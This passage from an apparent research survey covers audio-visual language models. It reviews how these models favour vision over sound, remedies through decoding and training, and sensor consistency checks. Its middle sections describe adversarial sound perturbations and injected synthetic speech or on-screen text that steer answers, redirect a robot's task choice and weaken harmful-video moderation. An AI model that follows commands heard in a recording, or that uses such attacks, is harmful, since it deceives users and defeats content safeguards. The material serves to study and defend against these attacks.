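| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 95% → 94% | 59% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 93% → 84% | 57% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77% → 59% | 47% → 25% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56% → 36% | 36% → 18% |

When the soundtrack didn't match the picture, the Gemini models' answers about the picture hardly changed, but their answers about the sound became much worse. Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 became less accurate about both. Qwen3-Omni-30B, though larger, did worse on conflicting sound than the older model with 7 billion parameters.

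Chen and colleagues also removed one input at a time. When they replaced the matching sound with silence, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on sound questions rose from 47% to 54%. When they kept the sound but made every frame black, accuracy fell to 34%. So the picture was more useful to this model than the sound, even for questions about the sound. Text can outweigh both. A false caption lowered the model's accuracy on picture questions to 38%.

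Other benchmarks mostly show the same preference for vision. *Tri-PvP* (2026) presents evidence either directly, as a sight or a sound, or as a statement, and finds this preference in almost every condition across five models. *AVI-Bench* (2026) finds that removing the conflicting input raises most models' scores, so the conflict causes some of the errors. But *C³PO* (2026) describes cases where models rely too much on text or sound and overlook the picture. Visual dominance is therefore common but can reverse depending on the task.

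### Sound information that does not reach the answer

Selvakumar and colleagues looked for the cause inside the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They had the model describe 250 ordinary clips and 250 with a soundtrack unrelated to the picture, and another language model graded the descriptions. Its descriptions of the sound scored an average of 60% on ordinary clips and 23% on conflicting ones.

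The researchers then checked whether the model's internal layers contained information about the missing sounds. They used a method called the logit lens, which takes the numbers at a sound token in an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, which normally selects the next word. If the result is "drill" or "keyboard", the token contains usable information about that sound. By this measure, the model had internal information about 61% of the sounds in the conflicting clips, including some that its descriptions left out. Comparing this with the descriptions' score of 23% probably overstates the loss, because the description score also penalises invented sounds, while the internal score measures only how many of the real sounds appear.

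The attention weights show which layers use each input. In the first few layers, 40–50% of the attention from the words being generated goes to sound tokens, but this share soon drops almost to zero. Attention to picture tokens rises to 20–40% in the middle and later layers.

Attention alone does not show what causes an answer, so Selvakumar and colleagues set the attention from generated words to picture tokens to zero in nine neighbouring layers at a time. In the final layers, this improved descriptions of conflicting sound by about 50% in relative terms, which is strong evidence that the picture was suppressing usable sound information. Blocking the sound tokens in those layers made the descriptions up to 50% worse. The researchers describe the recovery as approaching the level for ordinary clips. But a 50% relative gain on a score of 23% would give only about 35%, so how complete the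 recovery was depends on the starting score in this test, which used a different instruction.

MiniCPM-o 2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1 gave similar results, although blocking the picture helped MiniCPM-o less. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from training, because developers often add sound to a model that already handles pictures and text. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that receives no sound. For 85% of the words describing sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni chose one of Qwen2.5-VL's top three predictions. This comparison is less conclusive than the intervention because half the clips had matching sound, which a model can legitimately predict from the picture, and because Qwen2.5-VL also received the words Qwen2.5-Omni had already written.

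*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) divided the score of each generated word among the tokens the model drew on. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, picture tokens supplied 41% of the score for words that name a sound's source, such as "baby", and sound tokens supplied 5%. For words that name the sound itself, such as "crying", the shares were 26% and 9%. When picture and sound showed different events, words for the heard event drew more on sound than on picture in most of the nine models. Sound can therefore determine a word even though vision generally dominates. The method covers only words the models wrote, so it cannot explain why they left other sounds out. Picture tokens may also carry some sound information by the later layers, because tokens exchange information as they pass through the model.

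### Late commitment to a preferred answer

In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation, which they call prior dominance: a model settles on an answer it tends to prefer and gives too little weight to the conflicting evidence. They applied the logit lens to VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV on 1,281 conflicting clips and found that its leading answer stopped changing around layer 25.5, near the end of the network. They also found 21 attention units in layers 15 to 18 that seemed to help with conflicts, because switching off any one of them increased the number of failures. In their view, the model detects the conflict in these layers and then overrides it.

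The evidence for this sequence is weak. The search for helpful units used 100 clips and counted a unit if it made a difference of one percentage point, which is a single clip. The model could also normally reach its final answer late, and the researchers report no comparison with matching clips. They acknowledge that the link is only correlational and that the late layers may just pass on earlier results.

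Their behavioural evidence has a similar problem. Another model, InternVideo2, scored 60% on the full benchmark but only 28% on the conflicting clips. The researchers conclude that the conflicts misled it, because guessing should yield 50%. But the correct answer was "no" for 92% of those clips. A model that answered "yes" three-quarters of the time, whatever the clip, would score

0.92 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.29.

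A preference for "yes" could thus produce nearly the same result even if the conflict had no effect. The training experiments support this part of the explanation better. Three ways of tying picture and sound more closely together changed how often the model answered "yes", with shares ranging from 35% to 56%, but did not improve its accuracy, which stayed at 49–50% on the full benchmark.

The two explanations are compatible if the preferred answer comes from the picture. Both groups find relevant information in the model that does not determine the final answer, and place the decisive stage in the late layers. If the picture creates the preference, blocking it should let the sound influence the answer, whereas a fixed habit, such as answering "yes", should remain. Selvakumar and colleagues' intervention supports a visual cause for descriptions of sound, including in a version of VideoLLaMA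 2. For yes-or-no questions about whether picture and sound match, a fixed habit remains a good explanation, and nobody has run the same intervention on that task.

### Not hearing, not using and not reporting

A model can give a wrong answer about a sound for three reasons. It may never receive information about the sound in a usable form. It may receive the information but give it too little weight in the answer. Or it may be able to identify both the picture and the sound but not tell the user that they conflict.

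Selvakumar and colleagues detected 61% of the sounds with the logit lens, so failures to hear account for roughly 39% at most, and some of the missed sounds may have been present in a form the lens cannot detect. The improvement after blocking the picture shows that the model often had the information and did not use it. Failures to report need a separate test, because a model that correctly answers "dog" to a question about the sound and "church bell" to one about the picture may still describe the clip as normal.

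### Combining separate predictions

Conflict-aware decoding changes how a model chooses its words and requires no new training. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAD*, run the model on four versions of the input: picture and sound together, picture only, sound only, and the question alone. An older method, modality-adaptive decoding, already combines these four predictions. It asks the model whether the question concerns the sound, the picture or both, and weights the predictions accordingly. Deng and colleagues add a measure of conflict,

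C = g (D₁ + D₂) / 2.

D₁ is the difference between the sound-only and picture-only predictions. D₂ is the difference between the joint prediction and a mixture of those two. Both range from 0 to 1, and g is close to 1 when picture and sound are equally relevant to the question.

A large difference can also be useful, because picture and sound together may reveal something that neither shows alone. The method therefore calculates a second number, B, from the predictions. If the sound-only prediction is "no" and the picture-only and joint predictions are "yes", B is the reliability of the sound-only prediction minus that of the picture-only prediction, or zero if the result is negative. For example, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a B of 0.5. When C exceeds a threshold, the method shifts weight from the joint prediction to the separate ones in proportion to C × B.

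On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this raised accuracy from 70.9% to 85.0% on CMM and from 76.1% to 84.1% on AVHBench, two benchmarks that test whether models report sights and sounds that aren't there. The older weighting method alone reached 80.6% and 81.2%, about two-thirds of the gain. This may be partly because g is small when a question concerns only one sense. If the model correctly identifies sound as the only relevant sense, for example, the conflict step has almost no effect, and most of the improvement comes from the older method.

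AVHBench is also a mild test of conflict. Selvakumar and colleagues found that removing the picture lowered accuracy on the benchmark's questions about sound from 75.6% to 73.0%, so the picture did little to mislead the models.

Deng and colleagues tested accuracy on ordinary questions in only one model, VideoLLaMA2-AV, where it rose from 25.9% to 28.8% on one general benchmark and from 47.9% to 49.4% on another. The method requires more computation because it makes four predictions for each word instead of one. It also needs a fixed set of possible answers to calculate B, and free descriptions have no such set. It cannot help the model detect a sound that it misses even without the picture, or tell the user that the inputs conflict.

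### Training on conflicting pairs

A more direct remedy is to train the model on clips whose picture and sound disagree. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, pair two samples that have different answers to the same question, such as whether there is a cello sound. They combine each picture with each soundtrack to make four examples. In all four, the correct answer depends only on the input the question is about, so the model cannot find it by using the other input or by checking whether the two match.

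The same four combinations measure how much each input matters. Let m be the model's preference for the first sample's answer over the second's, with the image's sample as the first subscript and the soundtrack's as the second. The effects of sound and image are

E_sound = ½[(m₁₁ − m₁₂) + (m₂₁ − m₂₂)]

E_image = ½[(m₁₁ − m₂₁) + (m₁₂ − m₂₂)].

If m is 2 when the image and sound both come from the first sample, −2 when both come from the second, and 0 when they come from different samples, then the image and the sound each have an effect of 2. The image therefore accounts for half of the total effect, although it should account for none when the question is about sound.

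Ma and Lin started with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni in which the image's average share was 0.56. Training reduced it to 0.22 on held-out test questions. The written answers improved less. When picture and sound conflicted, the proportion of answers that followed the sound rose from 43% to about 57%. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, added another 9 points but left about a third of the answers not following the sound. In one of these, the model described a violin melody correctly but still answered from the image.

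Accuracy on ordinary examples suffered little. On a separate development set, it rose from 64% to 72% for questions about sound and fell from 83% to 81% for questions about the picture, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The score on a general benchmark changed by less than one point.

On AVHBench, however, the training did not reduce invented sounds. The model became better at recognising real sounds, with accuracy rising from 49% to 62% for objects that were visible and audible. For objects that were visible but silent, the study's overall figures imply that accuracy fell slightly, from about 75% to 74%.

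Chen and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 13,277 matching and conflicting clips. Its accuracy on sound questions about conflicting clips rose from 25% to 80%, and on picture questions from 59% to 94%. Part of this gain came from learning the categories and the form of the questions, since accuracy on sound questions about matching clips also rose, from 47% to 88%. Accuracy on sound questions fell from 35% to 28% when a long irrelevant text followed the question. The model learned to answer from the right input but not to recognise a conflict, since it stayed at 49.6%, no better than guessing, on AVHBench's test of whether picture and sound match.

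Models can learn to report conflicts, though this is a separate skill. For comparison, Ma and Lin trained a version to label mismatched examples as mismatches. It reported the mismatch in about a third of the conflicting cases, even when the question asked only about the sound. The study counted these responses as failures because they did not answer yes or no. That scoring is reasonable for testing whether a model answers the question, but a warning might be more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a recording.

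Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni to prefer responses that identify silence, a wrong soundtrack or a delay over plausible descriptions that overlook them. Average accuracy across the three problems rose by 28 percentage points, and scores on general benchmarks stayed almost the same. Training on delays alone barely improved accuracy on silence and wrong soundtracks, so a model trained to detect one kind of conflict may still miss the others.

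## Attacks through sound on systems that also see

An attacker would choose a sound to produce a particular wrong answer, which nobody did in the studies of mismatched soundtracks. Researchers have misled audio-visual models through sound alone since at least 2021, even though most of these models follow the picture when the two conflict. The methods have become simpler. An early one computed a separate audio disturbance for every clip, while a recent one adds a voice that states a wrong answer.

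### A fused model that does worse than the picture alone

In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) trained small networks to recognise events in short videos. One of their datasets, MIT-MUSIC, shows solo musicians each playing one of 11 instruments. One network converted six seconds of sound into 512 numbers, and another did the same with a single video frame. The model joined the two lists end to end, and a final layer used the combined list to choose the instrument.

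The attacker looks for small changes δ_a to the sound x_a and δ_v to the picture x_v that make the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(x_a + δ_a, x_v + δ_v, y), with |δ_a| ≤ ε_a and |δ_v| ≤ ε_v.

L is the training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The limits ε_a and ε_v apply to every sound sample and every pixel. Setting ε_v to zero leaves the picture untouched. The simplest method takes one step:

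δ_a = ε_a · sign(∂L/∂x_a).

The attack moves each sample by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss. These small changes add up because six seconds of sound at the study's sampling rate contain 66,150 samples. Suppose the loss changes by 0.001 for each unit of change in a sample, and each sample can move by at most 0.01. Moving every sample in the harmful direction raises the loss by 66,150 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.66. Moving each one in a random direction would typically change the loss by only about 0.003, because most of the effects cancel.

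On a test set of 104 videos, a model that used only the picture recognised the instruments in 85 (81.73%), and the fused model in 92 (88.46%). When Tian and Xu attacked only the sound with the one-step method, the fused model recognised the instruments in 52 (50%), fewer than the picture-only model, even though its picture was unaltered. With a ten-step version of the attack, it recognised them in seven.

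With sound, the fused model therefore got seven more videos right than the picture-only model in normal use, but 33 fewer under the one-step attack. By these figures, adding sound improves overall accuracy only if fewer than 17.5% of the clips are attacked, or about 8% with the ten-step attack. On Kinetics-Sounds, a larger and more varied dataset, the fused model's accuracy also fell under attack, from 72% to 33%, compared with 66% for the picture-only model.

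As in the camera-LiDAR detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked, nothing limits how far false features from one sense can outweigh correct ones from the other. Accuracy also depended on how the model combined the two lists of features. In a second set of experiments, the model that joined the lists end to end was 52% accurate under the one-step sound attack, but one that added them number by number was only 36% accurate. Adding mixes each corrupted sound feature into a picture feature, so the final layer can no longer weight the two differently.

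### A defence that pushes sound and picture apart

Since the sound and picture of a clip come from the same event, an obvious defence is to train the two networks to produce similar features. Tian and Xu tried this, and accuracy under the sound attack rose by only one point, from 52% to 53%. They then did the opposite and trained the model to minimise

L = L_class + (f_a · f_v) / (‖f_a‖ ‖f_v‖).

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. The second term is the cosine similarity of the sound features f_a and the picture features f_v, so the training now penalises similarity. The argument is that similar features duplicate each other, which wastes the information that only one sense provides. When the features differ, each network can group cello examples tightly together and away from flute examples, and an attacker has to alter a clip more to change its label.

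Accuracy under the sound attack rose to 70%, and accuracy on clean clips rose slightly. A second defense raised accuracy under attack to 73%. The model stored features from clean training clips and rebuilt each new clip's features from a few of the stored ones, which removed some of the disturbance. The defended model was still less accurate than the picture-only model, which scored 82%. On a third dataset, AVE, the defended model reached 58% under attack, compared with 65% for the picture alone.

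Tian and Xu tested another published defence, which scored 82% under the sound attack, the same as the picture-only model, but only 84% on clean clips. It had learned to make little use of the sound. Ignoring a sense is the easiest way to resist attacks through it, so a robustness score means little without the score on clean data. They proposed a measure that adds the two scores.

A later paper from the same university, *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), tested the defence against a stronger attack. Defences that train the model on attacked examples outperformed the others, including this one, by 10.9 points. The paper's attack works partly by making a clip's sound and picture features less similar. The defence has the same aim, but it shapes the features of all clips during training, while the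 attack moves one clip away from where the trained model would normally place it.

They also made 100 attacked clips with small models of this kind and gave them to the language model VideoLLaMA2. It misidentified the source of the sound in 74 of them, compared with 41 for an older attack method. The attack therefore also worked on a much larger model, but it altered both the picture and the sound.

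### One added sound for every clip

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues attacked VideoLLaMA2 through sound alone in *SoundBreak* (January 2026). They started from a recording of ringing bells and used the model's gradients to adjust it over many passes through a set of training clips. They then added the same ten-second sound to the soundtrack of every clip, repeating it in longer ones. This is a white-box attack, but the finished sound can be added to new clips without further computation. The success rate is the share of previously correct answers that changed to any wrong answer.

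The researchers tested six goals for the adjustment, separately and together. The table gives the success rates for sounds computed on AVQA, a set of questions about everyday videos, and tested on both AVQA and Music-AVQA, which covers musical performances.

| Goal of the adjustment | AVQA | Music-AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less probable | 10% | 11% |
| Change the audio encoder's output | 89% | 13% |
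| Reduce attention to the picture | 19% | 8% |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56% | 10% |
| Randomise attention | 17% | 10% |
| Change the language model's internal states | 15% | 10% |
| All six together | 96% | 14% |

The audio encoder is the network that converts the sound into numbers for the language model. The researchers attacked it by minimising the cosine similarity between its outputs for the original sound and for the sound with the addition. A similarity of 1 means that the two outputs point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The attack reduced the similarity to 0.50.

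The encoder is likely to be the weakest point. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes the encoder's output as the only channel through which sound can influence the language model. If that output is wrong, all 28 layers of VideoLLaMA2's language model work from false information, and none of them has access to the recording. An attack on the encoder is also simpler to compute, because it requires no correct answers and the gradient passes through the encoder but not the 28 layers after it.

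However, the table probably exaggerates the encoder's lead. The 10% for the first goal comes from a run of 300,000 adjustment steps on 2,000 clips. Other runs with the same goal reached 64% after 200,000 steps on 1,000 clips, 79% after 200,000 steps on 10,000 clips, and 93% after 500,000 steps. The run in the table was therefore unusually poor and understates what the method can achieve. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the starting point. The encoder attack was also much weaker on other models, reducing the similarity only to 0.74 on Qwen2.5-Omni's own encoder and to 0.93 on Qwen3-Omni's, so the evidence that the encoder is a bottleneck comes mainly from VideoLLaMA2.

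### What the 96% consists of

The combined attack reduced VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%. If each question has four options, random guessing would score about 25%, so the added sound must do more than drown out the original. It may steer the model towards wrong options, or the model may stop answering in the format the scoring expects. The model's average confidence fell only slightly, from 0.93 on clean clips to 0.85 on successful attacks, so a monitor that looks for low-confidence answers would detect little.

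The attack also gave the sound more influence than the picture, reversing the usual pattern, even though the model still received the correct picture. The average attention score for sound tokens rose from 9 to 29, while the score for picture tokens fell from 15.5 to 13.3.

Hussain and colleagues describe the most effective attacks as causing little perceptible distortion. They measured distortion by applying an image-comparison metric to spectrograms, and did not ask anyone to listen. By their signal-to-noise figures, the disturbance had about 1.5 times the energy of the original soundtrack in the encoder attack and four times in the combined attack, so a listener would almost certainly notice it.

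Loudness alone doesn't explain the errors, though. The sound computed to make the correct answer less probable was the loudest, with 14 times the energy of the original, but it changed only 10% of the answers. The study doesn't report adding the original bell recording at the same volume, which would have been a useful control.

When the researchers computed a sound on Music-AVQA with the encoder goal, it succeeded 89% of the time on that dataset and 2% on AVQA. The low rate of 14% on Music-AVQA therefore does not mean that the model answers questions about music more reliably. Each sound works on recordings like those used to compute it, so an attacker would need to know what kind of videos the model will receive.

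The evidence on transfer between models is limited. Sounds computed on VideoLLaMA2 succeeded 5% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni and 4% on Qwen3-Omni, but this test used the weak run that reached only 10% on VideoLLaMA2, so there was little to transfer. *SoundBreak* gives no such rates for the encoder attack. The sound that reduced the similarity to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder left it at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other two, which suggests that the attack transfers poorly between different encoders. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* points out that many deployed models reuse the same open encoder. A sound computed for that encoder could affect all of them, but *SoundBreak* did not test this.

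All these experiments added the sound to the recording digitally. A loudspeaker, the echoes in a room and a microphone would each change the waveform, and nobody has shown that this attack still works after these changes.

### A voice that states the wrong answer

Attacks that use ordinary speech require none of this computation. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) mixed a synthetic voice into the soundtracks of videos and left the pictures unchanged. The voice names one of the wrong answers to the question the model will be asked, so the attacker must know the question in advance but needs no access to the model.

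The two main kinds of test used WorldSense and MMA-Bench. WorldSense asks multiple-choice questions about fairly long videos with a lot of speech, and the added voice repeatedly announced a wrong option as the answer. MMA-Bench asks separate questions about picture and sound, and the added voice said the clip showed a different object. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the attacker's answer, without and with the added speech.

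| Model | WorldSense | MMA-Bench, picture | MMA-Bench, sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% → 43.4% | 0.2% → 0.8% | 0% → 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.0% → 32.2% | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 1.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 14.4% → 61.4% | 0% → 5.2% | 0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% → 60.6% | 0% → 24.3% | 0.5% → 34.9% |

On WorldSense, the accuracy of Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 69% to 37%. The share of answers matching the attacker's choice rose by about as much, so the speech redirected the model's answers rather than just confusing it. On MMA-Bench's picture questions, the speech had almost no effect on either Gemini model.

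Several differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap. The voice announces an answer in WorldSense but only names an object in MMA-Bench. A WorldSense question has four options, while an MMA-Bench clip can belong to any of 49 categories. WorldSense was also harder for both Gemini models, which answered only about two-thirds of its questions correctly but recognised the object in about 97% of the original MMA-Bench clips. A hint has more influence on a model that is uncertain, and in a video full of talk the correct answer may well come from something a person says. Chen and Ghadiyaram did not try the same wording on both benchmarks, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

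A model can appear robust because it barely understands speech. PandaGPT, an older model, chose the attacker's answer on WorldSense 25% of the time without the speech and 26% with it, which the researchers attribute to its poor speech recognition. However, accurate sound recognition does not by itself make a model vulnerable. The two Gemini models were equally accurate on MMA-Bench's original sound questions, at 95%, yet the added speech redirected Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview less often than the other.

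The voice in these tests was loud. To test how noticeable it was, Chen and Ghadiyaram played videos to 16 participants with the voice at different volumes. At one low volume, participants noticed the voice in 23% of ratings and never understood all the words. The voice at that volume raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the attacker's answer on WorldSense from 18.3% to 21.9%. At full volume, participants always noticed the voice, and the rate was 54.7%. Speech that most people miss can therefore influence the model, but the effect is about a tenth of that at full volume. The estimates of what people notice are rough because each volume received only about two dozen ratings, and the participants saw different videos from those used to test the model.

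### Speech and on-screen text together

An attacker who can edit the video can also write the wrong answer across the picture. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested misleading speech and on-screen text on MMA-Bench, separately and together. In the last column, speech and text named different wrong answers, and the two figures give the share of answers that followed each.

| Model and question | Speech only | Text only | Both, matching | Both, conflicting (speech / text) |
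|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, picture | 24% | 50% | 83% | 21% / 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, sound | 35% | 46% | 83% | 21% / 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, picture | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0% / 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, sound | 6.7% | 12.2% | 17.7% | 7.0% / 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, picture | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% / 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, sound | 1.7% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 5.5% / 3.7% |

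On-screen text was more effective than speech in every row, even for questions about the sound. This fits the preference for visual information found in earlier studies, but it may also reflect the models' extensive training in reading text in images.

Chen and Ghadiyaram conclude that matching speech and text reinforce each other. A calculation supports this for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. If speech and text each misled the model independently, at least one would mislead it on 1 − (1 − 0.24)(1 − 0.50), or about 62%, of the picture questions. The measured rate was 83%, so agreement between the two false cues added to their effect. For Gemini 3.7 Flash on sound questions, the same calculation gives 18%, almost exactly the measured rate, so independent effects are enough to explain its result.

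When speech and text named different answers, the model followed any one false cue less often, but its accuracy hardly improved. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on picture questions fell by 56 points with conflicting cues and by 60 with matching ones. On sound questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost more accuracy with conflicting cues (8.4 points) than with matching ones (5.2 points). Contradictions between the added cues are an obvious sign of tampering, since at least one cue must be false. The models were not asked to report such signs, and their answers suggest that they made little use of them.

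### A robot that hears two instructions

Chen and Ghadiyaram also tested whether speech could change the task a robot selects. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received two camera images of a tabletop scene and a spoken instruction, and had to choose the matching task from a list of ten, such as opening a particular drawer. Each task had 20 versions of the scene, for a total of 200 trials. The attack kept the real instruction and added speech that named another task. In one condition, the front camera's image also contained matching text.

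| Added content | Correct task | Attacker's task | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 0 | 20 |
| Unrelated speech | 180 | 0 | 20 |
| Misleading speech | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Misleading speech and text | 41 | 140 | 19 |

Misleading speech alone led the model to choose the attacker's task in 50 trials, but the number of correct choices fell by only 30. The model already chose a wrong task in 20 trials without an attack, and in those trials it seems to have switched to the attacker's task. With text added, the model chose the attacker's task in 140 trials. The study reports no result for the text alone, so it is unclear how much the speech contributed. In the MMA-Bench tests, text influenced this model more than speech did.

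The model's choice depends mostly on the spoken words, which change with the task but not with the version of the scene. The 200 trials may therefore be closer to ten independent tests than to 200. No robot moved during the experiment. The model only selected a task, which a separate controller would have had to carry out.

This failure also differs from misjudging a video. The images show which tasks are possible, but only the user's words determine which one is right. When there are two spoken instructions, the model has to identify which voice is the user's, and more accurate vision would not help with that.

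### Training on misleading speech

As a defence, Chen and Ghadiyaram fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to give the correct label for 998 ten-second clips in which a voice named the wrong sound. The voice, wording and loudness all differed from those in the WorldSense attack, so testing the model on that attack measured whether the training generalised.

Training on clips with false speech helped only partly, reducing how often the model chose the attacker's answer on WorldSense from 60.6% to 52.0%. Training on the same clips without the false speech reduced it to 58.3%, so about six of the nearly nine points came from learning to resist the voice. Two repeat runs with different random settings gave similar results.

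Accuracy under attack rose by less, from 24% to 28%, and remained far below the model's 49% on clean videos. The model trained on attacked clips did not give the attacker's answer on 107 questions where the model trained on clean clips did, but on 48 of them it gave a different wrong answer.

### Perception or obedience

A model that repeats the announced answer may have given the speech too much weight as evidence about the scene, which is a failure of perception. Or it may have treated the voice as a person entitled to tell it what to answer, which is misplaced obedience. Better weighing of picture and sound would help with the first problem, while the second calls for a model that separates its user's instructions from whatever it hears in a recording.

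In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed voice commands into a user's speech. Gemini 3 Pro, acting as an agent with simulated tools, followed them 69% of the time on average, which is a clear case of obedience. An announcement such as "The answer is B" is harder to classify because it is worded as a statement but tells the model what to reply.

Changing the wording provides some evidence. Chen and Ghadiyaram compared five kinds of added sound on WorldSense and measured how often two models chose the attacker's answer.

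| Added sound | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16% | 16% |
| Unrelated speech | 17% | 13% |
| Announcement of the option's letter | 23% | 33% |
| Announcement of the option's full text | 64% | 36% |
| AI-written hint towards the option | 82% | 61% |

A letter contains no information about the scene, so when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite follows it, the model is accepting an announced answer, not misjudging what the video shows. The letter worked almost as well on this model as the full text, which suggests that it follows instructions, or at least defers to anyone who claims to know the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reacted much more strongly to the full text, so the content seems to matter more to its response, though it may also have recognized the single letter incorrectly.

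A test of content moderation also suggests that models follow spoken instructions to some extent. Without added speech, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B labelled 26% of a set of harmful videos as harmful. Adding a voice that repeated a few reassuring words reduced this to 20%, and adding a spoken sentence that called the video safe and told the model which label to return reduced it to 8%. However, the sentence also made a complete claim about the video, unlike the repeated words, so the command may not explain the whole difference.

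Other results fit less well with the idea that the model is obeying the voice. Chen and Ghadiyaram added a reminder to the WorldSense prompt that told Qwen2.5-Omni-7B not to trust spoken or written directions about how to answer. The attacker's share fell only from 60.6% to 58.8%. If the model had mistaken the voice for its user, the reminder should have helped more. But a small model may not follow such a reminder reliably, and the reminder may not cover an announced answer, which is not strictly a direction.

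In the previous year's MMA-Bench study, a soundtrack from a different category, containing no instructions, lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on picture questions by 18 points. The false speech lowered it by 13. An irrelevant sound can therefore reduce this model's accuracy at least as much as a false statement, although the earlier study replaced the original soundtrack and this one kept it.

The researchers also measured how much the speech raised the score of the attacker's option relative to the other wrong options inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using 113 WorldSense questions. In one of the late layers, the speech raised this relative score on 105 questions, including 27 of the 28 that the model answered correctly both with and without the attack. The speech therefore affects the model even when its answer stays correct. This resembles a gradual weighing of evidence, but partly following an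 instruction could produce the same pattern.

Trusting the voice can be reasonable, because a narrator's words are often the best evidence in a video. A person who could not tell the answer from the picture might also believe them. The 16 participants reported only whether they noticed and understood the voice. They did not answer the WorldSense questions, so there is no human error rate to compare with the models'.

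Chen and Ghadiyaram leave open how much speech perception, fusion and instruction-following each contribute. An experiment could separate them by playing different soundtracks over the same clip, such as a video of a cat, and asking the model only what the picture shows. The soundtracks could be a dog barking, a voice remarking that there is a dog, and a voice telling the model to answer "dog". If the bark misled the model as often as the command, the fault would be in how the model combines picture and sound. If only the command worked, training the model to weigh the two inputs better would not solve the problem.

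## Checks that compare one sensor with another

Audio-visual models rarely detect contradictions between their inputs, and driving software long had the same weakness. In 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reported that no open-source driving platform tested whether the objects it detected were physically possible. A consistency check adds such a test by comparing a sensor's data with another sensor's, with the laws of physics or with earlier data, and raises an alarm when the mismatch exceeds a threshold.

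Several defences check whether sensors are consistent with one another. Khan and colleagues still list the absence of such defences among the field's main gaps, which is too strong if taken literally, but most checks with published test results do examine data from only one sensor.

### Camera against LiDAR, lips against voice

LIFE makes three comparisons, according to Hallyburton and colleagues. It matches the objects the LiDAR detects with those the camera detects. It also finds distinctive points in the camera data and checks them against the LiDAR's distances. Finally, a trained model predicts what each sensor should record next, and LIFE compares the prediction with the data that arrive. All three comparisons can reveal a conflict, but only the third can also suggest which sensor caused it, provided the earlier data were sound.

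The tests of LIFE used a stereo camera, which measures distance itself, and false LiDAR points placed without regard to the camera. Such points are the easiest kind of spoofing for this check to catch, since false points in line with a real car would conflict far less with the camera data.

In *Cross Modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring*, Chen, Liu and Pei (2021) trained a network to match a camera image with a LiDAR point cloud at the pixel level. A poor match reveals faults such as lost synchronisation. They generated the faults artificially from KITTI recordings, so their promising results concern malfunctions rather than attacks.

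Speech allows a similar comparison, because a speaker's lip movements have to fit the sound. Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, used this to detect attacks on programs that recognise speech from both. A network measures the distance d between the lip movements and the sound at several time offsets. The usual confidence score for synchrony is

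confidence = median(d) − min(d).

In a genuine clip, one offset fits much better than the rest. If the smallest distance is 6 and the median is 13, the confidence is 7. The disturbance an attack adds worsens the fit, so the smallest distance might rise to 10 and the confidence fall to 3. The researchers found the method effective on two speech datasets, but it needs a visible speaker, so it can't check a narrator's voice that announces a wrong answer over a street scene.

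### Light that passes through a car

CARLO relies on the fact that a laser pulse stops at the first solid surface. For each detected vehicle, it counts the points in front of the 3D box, inside it and behind it, as seen from the LiDAR, and calculates

g = N_behind / (N_front + N_inside + N_behind).

Suppose 2,000 pulses travel towards an apparent car 7 m ahead, and g is the fraction that reach objects behind it. If the car is real, perhaps 60 pulses pass through its windows, and g is 0.03. If the car is a phantom made of 200 false points, the other 1,800 pulses reach the road and buildings behind it, and g is 0.9.

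Points on the road surface blur this difference, so some real and false cars have similar values. CARLO sends those cases to a slower test, which divides the box into 25 cm cubes and calculates what share of them the pulses crossed freely. This test takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, but most vehicles don't need it, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

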